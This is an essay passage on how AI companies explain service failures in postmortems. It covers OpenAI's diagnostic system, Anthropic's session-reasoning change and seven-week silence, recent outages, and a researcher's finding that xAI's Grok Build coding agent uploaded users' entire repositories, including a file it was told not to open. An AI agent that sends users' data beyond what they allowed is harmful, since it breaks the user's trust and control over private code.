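Companies choose which failures to explain in public, so a handful of postmortems could represent only a small fraction of the faults they diagnose. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes an automated system that tracked more than 1,700 investigations of performance problems in just over three months and found the root cause of over 600. Most of these problems were probably too minor to interest anyone outside the company. They also concerned matters such as speed and availability, which are easier to measure than the quality of a reply, so the figures don't show how many faults like those in Claude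 Code go unreported.

Outsiders sometimes publish the first account of a failure. In July 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab intercepted the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the program was uploading users' whole code repositories, with their full history, to storage run by xAI. In one test on a 12 GB repository, about 192 KB went to the model and 5.1 GiB went to storage. The researcher recovered a file from an upload even though the agent had been told not to open it. A user who gives that instruction assumes that an unopened file stays on the computer. That assumption would be false even if the model followed the instruction, because another part of the wrapper sent the file. Willison quotes a later statement in which xAI said that it had switched off retention by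 default from 12 July and was deleting the data it had kept.

A company's postmortem is its own account of its failure. Anthropic says that it reduced the reasoning it kept in idle sessions to make them faster to resume. Cherny gave a slightly different reason on Hacker News, saying that returning to a very long session could use up much of a customer's allowance. One commenter suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to save its own money and was using speed as an excuse (InfoQ). The code change is consistent with all three motives, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. They can check a published prompt or a change in a program on their own computer, but they mostly have to take a company's word for what happened on its servers.

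The promptness of a postmortem also matters. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed that the problem was their own. Developers may have spent that time rewriting prompts that were not at fault, and some of those rewrites may still be in their files, correcting for faults that no longer exist.

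The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody publishes the number of changes that went well. Anthropic removed one workaround and exposed a hidden bug. If it had safely removed 200 others in the same year, its checks would look good and engineers would have reason to keep clearing out old workarounds, but if it had removed only three, they would have reason to be much more careful. The postmortems are compatible with either number. They show that an ordinary edit can expose an old fault, but not how often this happens or whether prompts are riskier to change than code.

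No account as detailed as these four seems to have appeared between October and the start of December 2026, although services continued to fail. On 27 November, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause of increased errors in Claude Fable 5.2, and six minutes later it announced that it had deployed a fix. Its notice, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), doesn't name the cause.

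OpenAI had disruptions on 30 November and 1 December. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that the company had not said what caused the errors on the second day. Early that morning, a smaller fault had affected only the pages and tools business customers use to track their usage. More than 80% of the problem reports the public submitted to the site Downdetector were about ChatGPT, which was working.
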